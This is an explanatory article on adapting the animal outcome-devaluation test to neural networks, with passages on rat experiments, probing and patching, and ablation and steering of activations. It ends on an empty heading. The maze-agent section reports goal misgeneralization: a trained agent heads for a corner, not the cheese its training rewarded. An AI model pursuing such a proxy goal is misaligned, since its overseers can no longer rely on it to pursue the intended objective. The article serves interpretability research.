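# Devaluing a network's goal by editing its internal outcome representation

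## Outcome devaluation in animals and its counterpart inside a network

Outcome devaluation is a test from animal psychology of whether an animal acts in order to get a particular outcome. An experimenter makes the outcome, usually a food, less desirable and then watches whether the animal does less of the action that used to produce it. If it does, its behaviour depended on what the action leads to and on how much that outcome is currently worth, which psychologists call goal-directed control. If the animal carries on as before, the situation is triggering the action regardless of the food's current worth, which is called habitual control. The two can look identical from the outside. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, gives the example of a light switch, which someone may flick in order to read a book or automatically on walking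 into a dark room.

The same uncertainty applies to an artificial neural network that plays a game or answers questions. A network trained to reach cheese in a maze may succeed because its moves depend on internal information about the cheese, or because training has tied certain moves to certain scenes. An experimenter can't make a network sick but can read and change any number inside it. In the network version of the test, the experimenter therefore finds the numbers that represent the outcome, removes or weakens them, and checks whether the network's choices shift as they should. Much of the reasoning behind this edit, including the ways a result can mislead, comes from experiments on rats that began around 1980.

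### The rat experiment in three stages

The standard example is a 1981 study by Adams and Dickinson, described in Perez and Dickinson's *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (2019). Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of pellet, either sugar or grain, while the other kind arrived regardless of what they did. The experimenters then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one kind of pellet, until they refused to eat it. For some rats this was the pellet they had earned by pressing, and for others it was the free one. The experimenters then returned the lever but delivered no pellets of either kind. Rats that had learned to refuse the earned pellet pressed less than rats that had learned to refuse the free one.

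The two groups differed in whether the lever had delivered the food they later lost their taste for. Both had been ill and both had lost their taste for a food, so neither malaise nor a general loss of appetite explains the difference in their behavior.

During training, the rat learns that pressing a lever brings food. This training was short in the early work. By Nelson's account, the rats earned 50 rewards at one per press and another 50 at about one per nine presses. The experimenter then devalues the food without the lever present, so that pressing never precedes the sickness. A rat that later presses less must have combined two things it learned separately, that pressing brings this pellet and that this pellet is now disgusting. The procedure has changed little since. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, rats went through five two-day cycles.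 On one day they had 15 minutes with one food and then an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. On the other day they had the second food and a harmless saline injection. Satiety is a gentler method, in which the experimenter lets the rat eat its fill of one food just before the test.

Experimenters withhold food during the test, a procedure called extinction, so that the animal cannot learn from the test itself that pressing the lever now leads to a bad outcome. If the lever still delivered the devalued pellets, a rat pressing purely out of habit would get a nauseating pellet and soon press less. It would behave like a goal-directed rat, although punishment had only weakened a habit. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed as much as control rats when no pellets came, but less than controls when the test included pellets. An experimenter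 who had run only the test with pellets would have wrongly concluded that the pressing was goal-directed.

Withholding the food also forces the rat to rely on memory. *The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning* (2000) reports that damage to the brain's taste region weakened the effect of satiety on lever pressing and chain pulling, but only when the rats received no food during the test. A rat that receives food can apparently register afresh that it has had enough. Otherwise it must use a stored representation of the outcome, which is why the animal test is a useful model for a network.

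### An experiment with two actions

Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, for example a lever press and then a chain pull. The rats first worked for water, then had a single 30-minute session in which the sequence earned sugar solution. Eight rats received an injection of lithium chloride immediately afterwards. The other eight received it six hours later, a delay at which earlier experiments had found no devaluation.

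The groups behaved similarly during the sugar session. The immediate group averaged 5.8 first actions and 6.9 second actions a minute, and the delayed group averaged 5.5 and 6.5. The next day, without sugar, the immediate group performed the second action less than the delayed group did (F(1,14) = 11.9), but the groups did not differ on the first action (F < 1). When sugar returned in a later session, both groups began at similar rates, and the immediate group then quickly reduced both actions. The extinction test omits sugar to prevent this new learning.

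Devaluing the food therefore affected one action but not the other in the same animals. In a second experiment, every rat had the immediate injection, and half tasted the sugar again before the test. Those rats also performed the first action less. Balleine and colleagues call this incentive learning, meaning that the rat has to learn by tasting the food that it has become unpleasant before that knowledge can govern an action some distance from the food. Not everyone agrees that this step is necessary. Rescorla found that responding dropped after a single pairing of food and illness, with no second taste. Balleine and colleagues point to the apparatus as a possible explanation, since rats in their earlier experiments had to push a panel to reach the food, which put the lever press one step further from the reward.

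Researchers also disagree about what the drop in the second action means. Balleine and colleagues attribute it to a Pavlovian process, a reaction to signals of food that does not depend on knowing what the action achieves. In *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, Drummond and Niv interpret the same pattern as planning, in which an animal can work out the consequences accurately close to the reward but falls back on habit further away. A drop after devaluation therefore shows that the outcome's worth affects the action, but does not show which process is responsible.

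### Goals, habits and the brain

An action that begins as goal-directed can turn into a habit. Nelson describes a 1982 experiment by Adams in which rats pressed a lever to earn either 100 or 500 food rewards before the food was devalued. After 100 rewards, rats with an aversion to the food pressed less than controls. After 500, they pressed about as much as controls, even though they too cut back once they received the food during the test.

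The length of training alone is a poor guide to whether behaviour is habitual or goal-directed. Perez and Dickinson note that training on an interval schedule, which rewards the first press after some time has passed, tends to produce habits, whereas a ratio schedule, which rewards according to the number of presses, tends to keep behaviour goal-directed. This held even when the experimenters matched how often a press was rewarded on the two schedules. Rats that choose between two actions with two different foods also stay sensitive to devaluation for longer. In people, the effect of practice has been hard to reproduce. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* describes five attempts to induce habits by extended training, made between 2011 and 2016, all of which failed. The same caution applies to networks, whose training involves far more repetitions than any rat's.

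Brain lesions give the best evidence that the two kinds of control are separate. In *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) trained rats to press a lever for sucrose on interval schedules, which normally produce habits, and then made the sucrose unpleasant. Rats given sham surgery kept pressing the lever, while rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, refrained from pressing it. Both groups had cut their sucrose consumption by a similar amount, so the lesion had not made the aversion stronger. Damage to the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum did not have this effect.

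Damage to the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the rat's brain, has the opposite effect. As Nelson recounts, rats with this damage ignored devaluation even after brief training, when healthy rats still respond to it. Rats with damage to the infralimbic cortex, just below, remained sensitive to devaluation after long training. Temporarily switching off the infralimbic cortex in rats that had already formed a habit restored goal-directed behaviour, which suggests that the knowledge linking action to food had survived but was being suppressed. Balleine, in *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, interprets the striatal findings similarly, arguing that the goal-directed and habitual processes both run all the time and compete for control.

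A little arithmetic makes the difference plain. A goal-directed system can compute the value of an action a from its possible outcomes o:

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) · v(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability that the action brings the outcome and v(o) is what the outcome is worth now. Sickness or satiety lowers v(o), and V(a) falls at once, with no need to try the action again. A habit system, in the account Drummond and Niv give, keeps only a running score Q(a) for each action. In a task with a single step, it updates the score after each reward r:

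Q(a) ← Q(a) + α · (r − Q(a))

The constant α sets the speed of learning. Q(a) does not record which outcome past rewards came from, so a change in the worth of one food does not affect it until the animal acts again and receives something worse than before. Researchers call the first kind of computation model-based, because it needs a model of what leads to what, and the second model-free.

*Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) tested this link in 90 people who played an online game for gold and silver coins. Partway through, the players learned that the container for one kind of coin was full, so more of those coins would be worthless, though every choice still cost a cent. The game hid all results during the test. Players whose earlier choices had shown more model-based learning were better at holding back from the worthless coins. Model-free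 learning was not related to how well players held back.

### The parts of a network

A policy network is a neural network that takes in a description of the current situation, such as a picture of a maze, and gives a probability for each available action. It computes these probabilities using many numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which can then stay fixed. An activation is a number the network computes from a particular input on the way to its output, so activations differ from one maze to the next even when the weights are fixed.

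Networks that process images usually arrange their activations in grids called channels. Each cell in a channel corresponds to a place in the image, so a channel with high values around the cheese and low values elsewhere carries information about where the cheese is.

An outcome representation is the set of activations that carry information about a particular outcome, such as where it is or how good it is. It may be one or more channels, or a direction, meaning a particular pattern across many activations. A representation is evaluative if it carries information about how favourable something is to the system, as opposed to what or where it is.

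Researchers can change a network's activations in several ways without changing its weights. Ablation removes information by setting activations to zero or to an average value, or by deleting one direction from them. Steering adds a multiple of a chosen vector (a list with one number per activation) while the network runs. Resampling replaces some activations with those the same network produced on a different input. An edit that makes the agent head for a different target is called retargeting.

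### From the rat to the network

| Part of the test | In the rat | In the network |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Pressing a lever earns a food | Ordinary training, after which the weights stay fixed |
| Devaluation | Sickness or satiety, away from the lever | An edit to the activations that represent the outcome |
| Comparison | The same illness, paired with another food or with none | A control edit: matched in size, on unrelated activations or in a random direction |
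| Test | The lever returns but no food comes | The network chooses with the edit in force and no further training |

Experimenters keep the spoiled food away from a rat during the test because the rat would learn from encountering it. Fixing a network's weights also prevents new learning, with the advantage that the network can reach its target repeatedly without its weights changing. However, some networks carry activations forward from one step to the next, and a language model takes in the whole text so far, so these systems can still adjust to what has just happened. For them, withholding the outcome still makes sense, and the cleanest measurement is the choice the network makes before it encounters the outcome.

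The devaluation itself is the weakest point in the mapping from animals to networks. An experimenter who feeds a rat until it is full does not need to know where its brain represents the value of food, because the rat's own motivational system lowers that value. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* proposes a brain model in which satiety changes the animal's internal state, and the basolateral amygdala and insular cortex link that state to the food representations that bias its choice of action. Even Gillan's players, who had only read that a container was full, worked out what this meant for their choices. With a network, the experimenter has to choose which activations to change and by how much. If the experimenter edits the wrong activations, the network can appear indifferent to the outcome. Even an edit in the right place may hide the outcome from the network instead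 of lowering its value.

A further difficulty is that an edit acts during the computation that produces the network's choice. The rat falls ill in one session and chooses in another, so the illness cannot directly interfere with its muscles or the lever. An edit is more like a brief, reversible lesion than like the rat's illness. If the same activations also help the network navigate around walls, the edit will damage navigation along with the goal. The control edit is therefore as important as the second pellet was in 1981.

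Let p(a) be the probability that the intact network gives to action a in some situation, and p′(a) the probability with the edit in place. If the choice depended on the edited outcome, p′(a) should be lower than p(a) for actions that lead to it, from the first choice after the edit and without retraining. Because the probabilities sum to one, other actions must become more likely, and these should be sensible alternatives, such as taking the path to another target, rather than walking into walls. In situations that don't involve the edited outcome, the network should choose about as well as it did before.

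## Choosing the decision to test and locating the outcome's representation

Before editing, an experimenter needs a situation where the network must choose between at least two outcomes. If only one outcome is available and the network stops heading for it, the edit may have removed the goal or may have broken the network. With a second outcome available, a network that still works can pursue that one instead. The experimenter then has to find activations that represent one of the outcomes and show that the network's choices depend on them. Most of the evidence on both steps comes from a network that solves mazes. Work on a language model that moves around a small grid shows how the search for these activations can go wrong.

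### A maze with cheese and a corner

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that brings reward, to train networks to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. The mazes came from Procgen, a set of simple video games that generate new levels automatically. In the original game the cheese can be anywhere, but during training they always put it in the upper right corner. When they then tested the networks with the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the upper right corner. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent still finds its way competently but heads for something other than what its training rewarded.

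They also trained networks with the cheese placed randomly within a corner region, and varied the region's size. The larger the region, the more often the mouse found cheese elsewhere in the maze, although it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) closely studied one of these networks, which was trained with the cheese always in the top-right 5×5 squares.

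This network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the image and so preserve its layout. It trained on 100,000 mazes for 200 million moves. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. At each move the network receives a 64×64 colour picture of the whole maze and gives probabilities for going up, down, left or right, or staying put. It has no memory, so each choice depends only on the current picture.

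During training, running to the corner nearly always brought this mouse close to the cheese, so it had little reason to choose between the two. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a maze level "distinguishing" if some strategy that is ideal for reaching the corner does badly at reaching the cheese. If such levels are rare, training barely penalises a mouse that only seeks the corner. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a mouse that fails completely in a share α of the levels loses at most α on average. So if α is no larger than ε, training that stops within ε of the best possible score can produce a pure corner-seeker. In the paper's version of the maze game, ordinary training kept producing corner-seekers until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing.

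A devaluation test also needs levels where the routes to the cheese and the corner differ. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, a mouse with no information about the cheese will still walk over it.

Mini and colleagues therefore measure behaviour at the "decision square", where the mouse's shortest path to the cheese splits from its shortest path to the top-right corner. The mouse starts in the bottom left, and because the mazes contain no loops, there is exactly one shortest path to each destination. At the decision square, one move leads to the cheese and another to the corner, so the experimenter can read the probability of each move before the mouse reaches either destination.

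### When the mouse goes for the cheese

Mini and colleagues ran the intact mouse once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They discarded mazes that had no decision square or had the cheese in the top-right 5×5 region, where training had put it. That left 5,239 runs, or rollouts. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

They then tried to predict the outcome from the layout of each maze. Their method, logistic regression, adds up weighted features to estimate the odds of an event. With p as the probability that the mouse reaches the cheese, the final model had this form:

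log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ · (straight-line distance from cheese to corner) + b₂ · (steps from decision square to cheese) + b₃ · (straight-line distance from decision square to cheese)

Mini and colleagues started with eleven features, many of which overlapped heavily, and kept the three distances whose weights never changed sign across 2,000 random splits of the data. All three weights were negative, so the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese as any of the distances grew. The resulting model was right 82.4% of the time on mazes not used to fit it.

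The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.9%, whereas dropping either of the other distances lowered it by less than one percentage point. An earlier blog post by Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023), also titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, gives two mazes that illustrate this. The mouse takes a four-square detour to pick up cheese near the corner in one maze, but doesn't take a two-square detour in the other, where the cheese is further from the corner.

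The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is a stranger influence, because only the length of the path matters for saving steps. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby makes the mouse more likely to pursue it. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the number of steps matters. When they fitted the same model to thirteen networks with different training regions, the number of steps had a negative weight in every network, while the straight-line distance had a weight of zero in three and a positive weight in a fourth.

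In some mazes, the mouse ends up at neither the cheese nor the corner. Turner and colleagues first dismissed these cases as exceptions, but later decided that the two-goal description was too simple.

Before making an edit, an experimenter needs to know how likely the intact mouse is to move toward the cheese in each maze, because the edit can lower that probability by a large amount only if it starts high. Suppose an edit works perfectly and cuts the probability to 0.10 in every maze. The drop is 0.80 in a maze where the intact probability was 0.90, but only 0.05 in one where the cheese is far from the corner and the intact probability was 0.15, so the edit looks like a failure there. The average over many mazes would then depend as much on the choice of mazes as on the edit. The same problem arises with a rat that hardly presses the lever before devaluation, since its rate of pressing can't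 fall much.

The remedy is to compare the intact and edited networks at the same square of the same maze, and to choose the mazes using only the intact network's behaviour. The regression also helps predict what an edit should do. If an edit makes the cheese appear far from the corner, the mouse should mostly head for the corner, so that behaviour would count as a success rather than a null result.

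But the regression can't replace the edit, because a mouse acting from habit could produce the same statistics as one relying on an internal record of the cheese's location.

### Inspection, probes and resampling

Researchers have three main ways of looking for such a record, and they support different conclusions.

Inspection means changing one thing in the input and watching which activations change with it. In an image network, for example, a researcher can move the cheese around a maze and look for a channel whose high values move with it. A match shows that the activations vary with the cheese's position, but not that later layers depend on them. Inspection is also more likely to find representations that look meaningful to a person.

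A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains separately to predict a property, such as the goal's coordinates, from a network's activations. If it predicts accurately on new inputs, the activations contain information about that property or about something that usually accompanies it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that later layers may never use the information a probe decodes, and a flexible enough probe can score well by exploiting noise.

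Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a probe can decode and what a model uses. They gave factual statements to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, with instructions to judge them wrongly. They used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the model's activations down into thousands of separate features. They ranked these features by how closely each one aligned with an existing probe for truth, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common.

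Deleting 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped the model's answer between true and false on 13% of statements, and deleting 54 flipped 27%. Deleting features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. The model still gave valid answers throughout. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the difference was smaller, at 12% against 8.5%. The features a probe relies on therefore have some effect on the answer, but they are a poor guide to what drives it.

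Choosing a layer by probe accuracy can also lead an experimenter to edit the wrong one. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports an example in image networks that count objects. Replacing the objects' activations in the middle layers flipped the answer, although probes could recover little about the count there. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the objects' activations, but replacing those activations no longer affected the answer.

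Resampling, which language-model researchers usually call activation patching, directly tests whether the network uses a set of activations. If replacing them with activations from another input changes the output, something later in the network depends on them. The change alone doesn't show which information mattered, because two mazes differ in their walls as well as in where the cheese is. To identify that information, the experimenter has to compare replacements from an input that shares the property of interest with the original input and replacements from one that doesn't.

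### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The search in the maze network began with an edit that Turner and colleagues had already found to work. Subtracting a "cheese vector" about halfway through the network made the mouse ignore the cheese most of the time. Peli Grietzer, one of the team, looked through the channels this subtraction affected and noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. Setting the whole channel to zero weakened cheese-seeking slightly but reliably across dozens of mazes, with no other visible effect on behaviour. By moving the cheese and watching the channels, the team found that eleven of the layer's 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid, tracked it.

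That was inspection, so the team went on to test whether these eleven channels affect behaviour by carrying the cheese's location. The test works like this:

1. Take a maze and generate a second one with different walls but with the cheese in the same place.
2. Run the network on the second maze and store the values of the eleven channels.
3. Run the network on the original maze, overwrite the eleven channels with the stored values, and let the remaining layers finish as normal.
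4. Repeat with a second maze whose cheese is somewhere else.

If the channels carry only the cheese's location, replacing their values with those from another maze should not change the mouse's behavior when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. If the cheese is elsewhere in the other maze, the mouse should act as though the cheese had moved.

Across 200 mazes, Mini and colleagues found that replacing the channels' values with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most probable move at 40% of decision squares. Values from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it at 11%, so the channels must also carry a little other information, perhaps about walls. The difference of 29 percentage points is the effect of the cheese's location.

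Even a perfect set of channels would not have reached 100%. The borrowed location is sometimes down the same branch as the real cheese, so the best move stays the same. It can also be so far from the top-right corner that the mouse ignores it. When the borrowed values came from mazes with cheese in the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right instead, as expected from the behavioural study.

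A second measure gave a much weaker result. For 30 mazes, Mini and colleagues averaged the change in move probabilities over every open square, and did the same for eleven randomly chosen channels.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

These percentages look negligible beside 40% mainly because they are averaged over all the open squares in a maze. Most squares are in corridors, where the sensible move is the same for many positions of the cheese. In a maze with 100 open squares, a shift of 60 percentage points at two forks and none elsewhere would average 1.2 percentage points. Turner and colleagues also note that the average can't distinguish many tiny changes from a few large ones at central squares.

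The table also shows that replacing the eleven channels' activations with those from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed the move probabilities by 0.88%, compared with 0.60% for random channels. If the eleven channels carried only the cheese's location, this replacement should have had almost no effect. Turner and colleagues suspect that they had picked channels with an unusually strong influence on the network's moves in general. Replacing channel 55 alone changed the probabilities by 0.18% with the cheese in the same place and 0.31% with it elsewhere, while replacing channel 52, which they chose at random, changed them by 0.06% in both cases.

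Comparing the two columns for the same set of channels is fairer. Letting the cheese's location vary increased the effect of the cheese-tracking channels by 0.38 percentage points and reduced the effect of the random ones by 0.06. That fits the hypothesis, though the difference is small and comes from a small sample of mazes.

Counting changes in the most probable move has the opposite fault, since it can exaggerate an effect. If the two moves at a fork have probabilities of 51% and 49%, a tiny change is enough to reverse their order. Comparing the probability of the cheese move at the decision square before and after the edit avoids both problems.

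None of these tests measures how much the cheese is worth to the mouse. A reader of the blog post asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation rather than its belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that motivation here just means the part of the computation that draws the mouse towards wherever the cheese appears, so changing the apparent location changes the motivation. The resampling experiments varied only the cheese's position, so under either description they show that the network uses information about where the cheese is, but give no evidence that it represents the cheese's value.

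### A language model with a readable goal

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a goal inside GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model received a grid as text, with one token (the unit of text a language model processes) per cell, and chose one move at a time towards a goal square.

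Some grids gave the model a second thing to pursue, a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. They suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games and doesn't always suppress this association in favour of the goal in its instructions.

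In another set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on identical grids without a key. This is close to the choice a devaluation test needs, but the evidence that the key attracts the model is incomplete. Arghal and colleagues don't report how often the model took the same path when the key was absent, so some of the 67.3% could reflect a preference for one direction. Their finding that rotating or reflecting ordinary grids made no significant difference to performance doesn't rule this out, because their performance measures treat equally short paths as equally good.

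They searched for the goal's representation using simpler grids with no key. They trained probes on activations from layers 7, 15 and 23, at the tokens just before and just after the model's reasoning. A small neural network trained on the middle layer's activations before reasoning classified about 70% of cells correctly as wall, open space, agent or goal. On 11×11 grids, it reached about 76%, compared with 39% for a linear probe. The goal was among the easiest things to recover. The probe tended to mark several cells around the goal, but even on 15×15 grids its best guess was on average less than two steps away. Overall accuracy was 75% before the model reasoned and 60% after.

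Arghal and colleagues also checked the model's moves against the maps they had decoded. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal for the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong for the real grid, 57.9% would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. This suggests that the model may have used the information the probe recovered, but slightly more of its moves, about 87% averaged over the same grid sizes, were optimal for the real grid. Agreement of this kind can't show whether the model used that information.

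To test that, they made pairs of 7×7 grids in which either the agent or the goal had moved, so that the best moves in one grid were never the best in the other. They kept only pairs in which the model chose well in both grids. They then copied activations from one run into the other at one of four sites: all the grid tokens, only the changed cells, the tokens just before the reasoning, or the tokens just after it.

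Copying at a single layer did not change the predicted move in any of 456 runs. Copying at all layers at once did change it, although the paper's main text limits this effect to the grid tokens and the token immediately before the answer.

In a further set of control runs, the best move was the same in both grids, so copying activations should have changed nothing, and it changed nothing in all 144 runs. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that patching doesn't damage the model. But an edit with no effect at all would give the same result, so the control can show that an effective edit is harmless only if it used the all-layer patch. Arghal and colleagues do not specify which layers they patched in these runs.

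The 456 runs are also probably not all independent. Four sites, three layers and two directions of copying make 24 combinations, and 456 is 24 times 19, so the whole result may come from 19 pairs of grids.

### Why patching a single layer might do nothing

The most likely explanation for the null result is that information about the goal's location reached the answer by other routes. The model's move does depend on where the goal is, because moving the goal in the text changed the move, and so did patching every layer. A wrong choice of direction in the activations can't explain the result, because Arghal and colleagues replaced each token's activations whole.

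A language model of this type has a separate set of activations for every token at every layer, and each layer works only from the layer below. If someone replaced the activations of every token at layer 15, the model would have to give the other grid's answer. Arghal and colleagues replaced only some tokens. By layer 7, the activations of the other tokens could already contain information about the original grid, which later layers could use. Patching the grid tokens at every layer prevents this, because the other tokens never receive information from the original grid tokens. The null result therefore shows that the information was not confined to the tested tokens at any one layer. This is a narrower conclusion than Arghal and colleagues' own, which is that no single tested layer contains the information.

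Other experiments have found similar failures. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, gave one model examples of turning verbs into the past tense and another model examples of translating English into Spanish, but scrambled the examples so that they no longer demonstrated the task. They then copied in activations from a run with correct examples. Copying only the final token's activations at one layer achieved less than 2% of the improvement they got by copying at that layer and every later one.

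A language model may also keep going back to its instructions. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied a model writing programs made up of several small tasks. They found that the output of 122 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, represents the next task. When they copied that output into an unfinished program in another programming language, the model carried out the copied task there in up to 96% of cases. But when they blocked these heads from reading the task description, the model performed the task nearly as well as before. Performance dropped sharply only when they blocked 250 heads. They propose that the model repeatedly works out its goal from the prompt instead of carrying it forward. If GPT-OSS-20B does the same, a patch in one place would leave the original goal available everywhere else.

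The model's written reasoning could also make a moderate effect hard to detect. Arghal and colleagues note that by the time such a model answers, it has usually chosen a move in its reasoning and gives that move a probability close to 1. If the chosen move leads its nearest rival by 10 units of log-odds, its probability is about 0.99995. An edit that halved this lead would still leave the probability at 0.993 and the predicted move unchanged. Measuring the lead before the model has chosen a move in its reasoning would be a more sensitive test.

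Editing a single layer can work when a model has learned to keep the relevant information in one place. Shih and colleagues trained a model to write down the current state of a puzzle after every step, then edited part of the activations for that written state without changing the text. The model's next step followed from the edited state 80% of the time in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for edits of the same kind in random directions. When they changed the upcoming move, the answer changed to match, so the edit had altered the state the model used to compute its answer, rather than just pushing it towards a particular answer.

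For GPT-OSS-20B, the next step would be to extend the patch to more tokens and neighbouring layers until the move changes, then repeat the control with the same patch. The grids with two equal paths would suit this test. If the model's choice of path depends on a representation of the key, weakening that representation should remove any preference for the key's path and still let the model reach the goal.

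## Making the edit: ablation, subtraction and steering

Once an experimenter knows which activations carry information about an outcome, they can edit those activations in several ways. Some edits erase everything the activations carry, including information about other things. Others remove only what the outcome contributes, and still others go further, pushing the activations to values the network never produces by itself.

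### Seven versions of one small layer

Suppose a layer of a maze network has just two activations, h = (h₁, h₂). They are (5, 5) in a maze with cheese and (2, 1) in the same maze without it. The difference, c = (3, 4), is what the cheese contributes. Its length is 5, so the unit vector in the same direction is u = (0.6, 0.8).

The amount of h along u is h·u = 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂, which is 7 with cheese and 2 without. The vector w = (0.8, −0.6) is at right angles to u, and the amount of h along w depends on the walls. It is 1 in this maze and −1 in a second maze, with or without cheese. Later layers use the amount along w to avoid walls. They subtract 4.5 from the amount along u to get the log-odds of moving towards the cheese, so the probability of that move is 0.92 with cheese and 0.08 without.

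| Edit to (5, 5) | Result | Along u (cheese) | Along w (walls) | Probability of cheese move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 5) | 7 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Zero ablation | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Mean ablation | (2.7, 3.6) | 4.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Deleting the direction u | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Resampling from the second maze without cheese | (0.4, 2.2) | 2 | −1 | 0.08 |
| Subtracting c | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.08 |
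| Subtracting 2c | (−1, −3) | −3 | 1 | 0.0006 |

A maze with no cheese gives a probability of 0.08. The lower figures, which make the final row look best in the last column, come from amounts along u that no maze produces. A probability below 0.08 could be reasonable for a devalued outcome, since a rat that a food has made ill may actively avoid it. Here, though, the low probability is a by-product of the size of the edit.

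### What each edit does

**Zero ablation** sets the chosen activations to zero:

h ← 0

As a form of devaluation, zeroing the activations resembles a lesion because it removes all the information they carried, including information about walls. Zero is also not necessarily neutral. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it an arbitrary value, because nothing in training makes zero mean "no information". In the example, zero is lower than the 2 that the layer produces when there is no cheese.

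**Mean ablation** uses an average over a set of reference inputs:

h ← h̄

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes both the average and the variation around it, whereas mean ablation removes only the variation. The effect of mean ablation on a devaluation therefore depends on the reference inputs. The example averages over both mazes, with and without cheese, so the edited network represents the cheese as neither clearly present nor clearly absent. In a real cheese-tracking channel, averaging over mazes with cheese in random places would leave a faint signal everywhere. Averaging over the original training mazes would concentrate the signal in the top-right corner, so the edit would move the represented cheese there instead of devaluing it.

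Setting channels to their average activations can also do more damage than setting them to zero. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that it did significantly more damage in convolutional networks that classify small photographs. The maze network is convolutional too, so zero is a reasonable first choice there.

**Deleting a direction** subtracts the projection of h on a unit vector u:

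h ← h − (h·u)u

This spares the information about walls, but it sets the amount along u to zero, which may again be unnatural. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes a case where the amount along a direction is always large and hardly varies. It carries no useful information about the input, yet later layers rely on its being there, so deleting it does harm and makes the direction look important. The remedy is to move the amount along u to its average:

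h ← h − ((h − h̄)·u)u

For a devaluation, h̄ should be the average over inputs without the outcome. In the example this gives (2, 1), the network's activations on the maze without cheese.

The choice of u matters as much as the formula. *Centered Ablation* (2026) found that, among the directions it tested, the one that best separated two classes of input was the least effective to delete. Tiwari and colleagues found the same gap between what a probe can decode and what the network uses when they tested their probe for truth.

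**Resampling** copies activations from another input x̃, here one without the outcome:

h ← h(x̃)

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes resample ablation as probably the most principled kind, because the network actually produces the replacement values. In the example, it lowers the cheese signal by the right amount but also brings in information about the second maze's walls. Resampling from the same maze with the cheese removed avoids this.

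Copying only some of the activations can still produce an unnatural combination. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves this for a simple case in which natural activations all lie inside a circle. If the radius is 1, (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are both natural. Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (0.9, 0.9), which is outside the circle, 1.27 from the centre. Such an edit may also produce the expected behaviour for the wrong reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) recounts a finding that patching can work through a parallel pathway that is normally dormant, though researchers dispute how common this is.

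**Steering** by a negative multiple of a vector v subtracts a fixed amount:

h ← h − αv

The number α is the strength. Unlike deletion, steering makes the same change however much of v is already present. Subtracting c from (5, 5) removes the cheese signal, but subtracting it from (2, 1), where there is no cheese, gives (−1, −3). Steering is the easiest edit for devaluing an outcome by degrees, since α = 0.5 should weaken the outcome's pull less than α = 1. The same formula applies when v tracks how favourable an option is to a language model.

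A vector that changes behaviour as intended may not be the network's own representation of the outcome. Suppose the layer had a third activation that no later layer used. Subtracting (3, 4, 0) or (3, 4, 100) would then have the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that large language models have many such unused directions, so infinitely many vectors produce the same behaviour.

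### Subtracting the cheese vector

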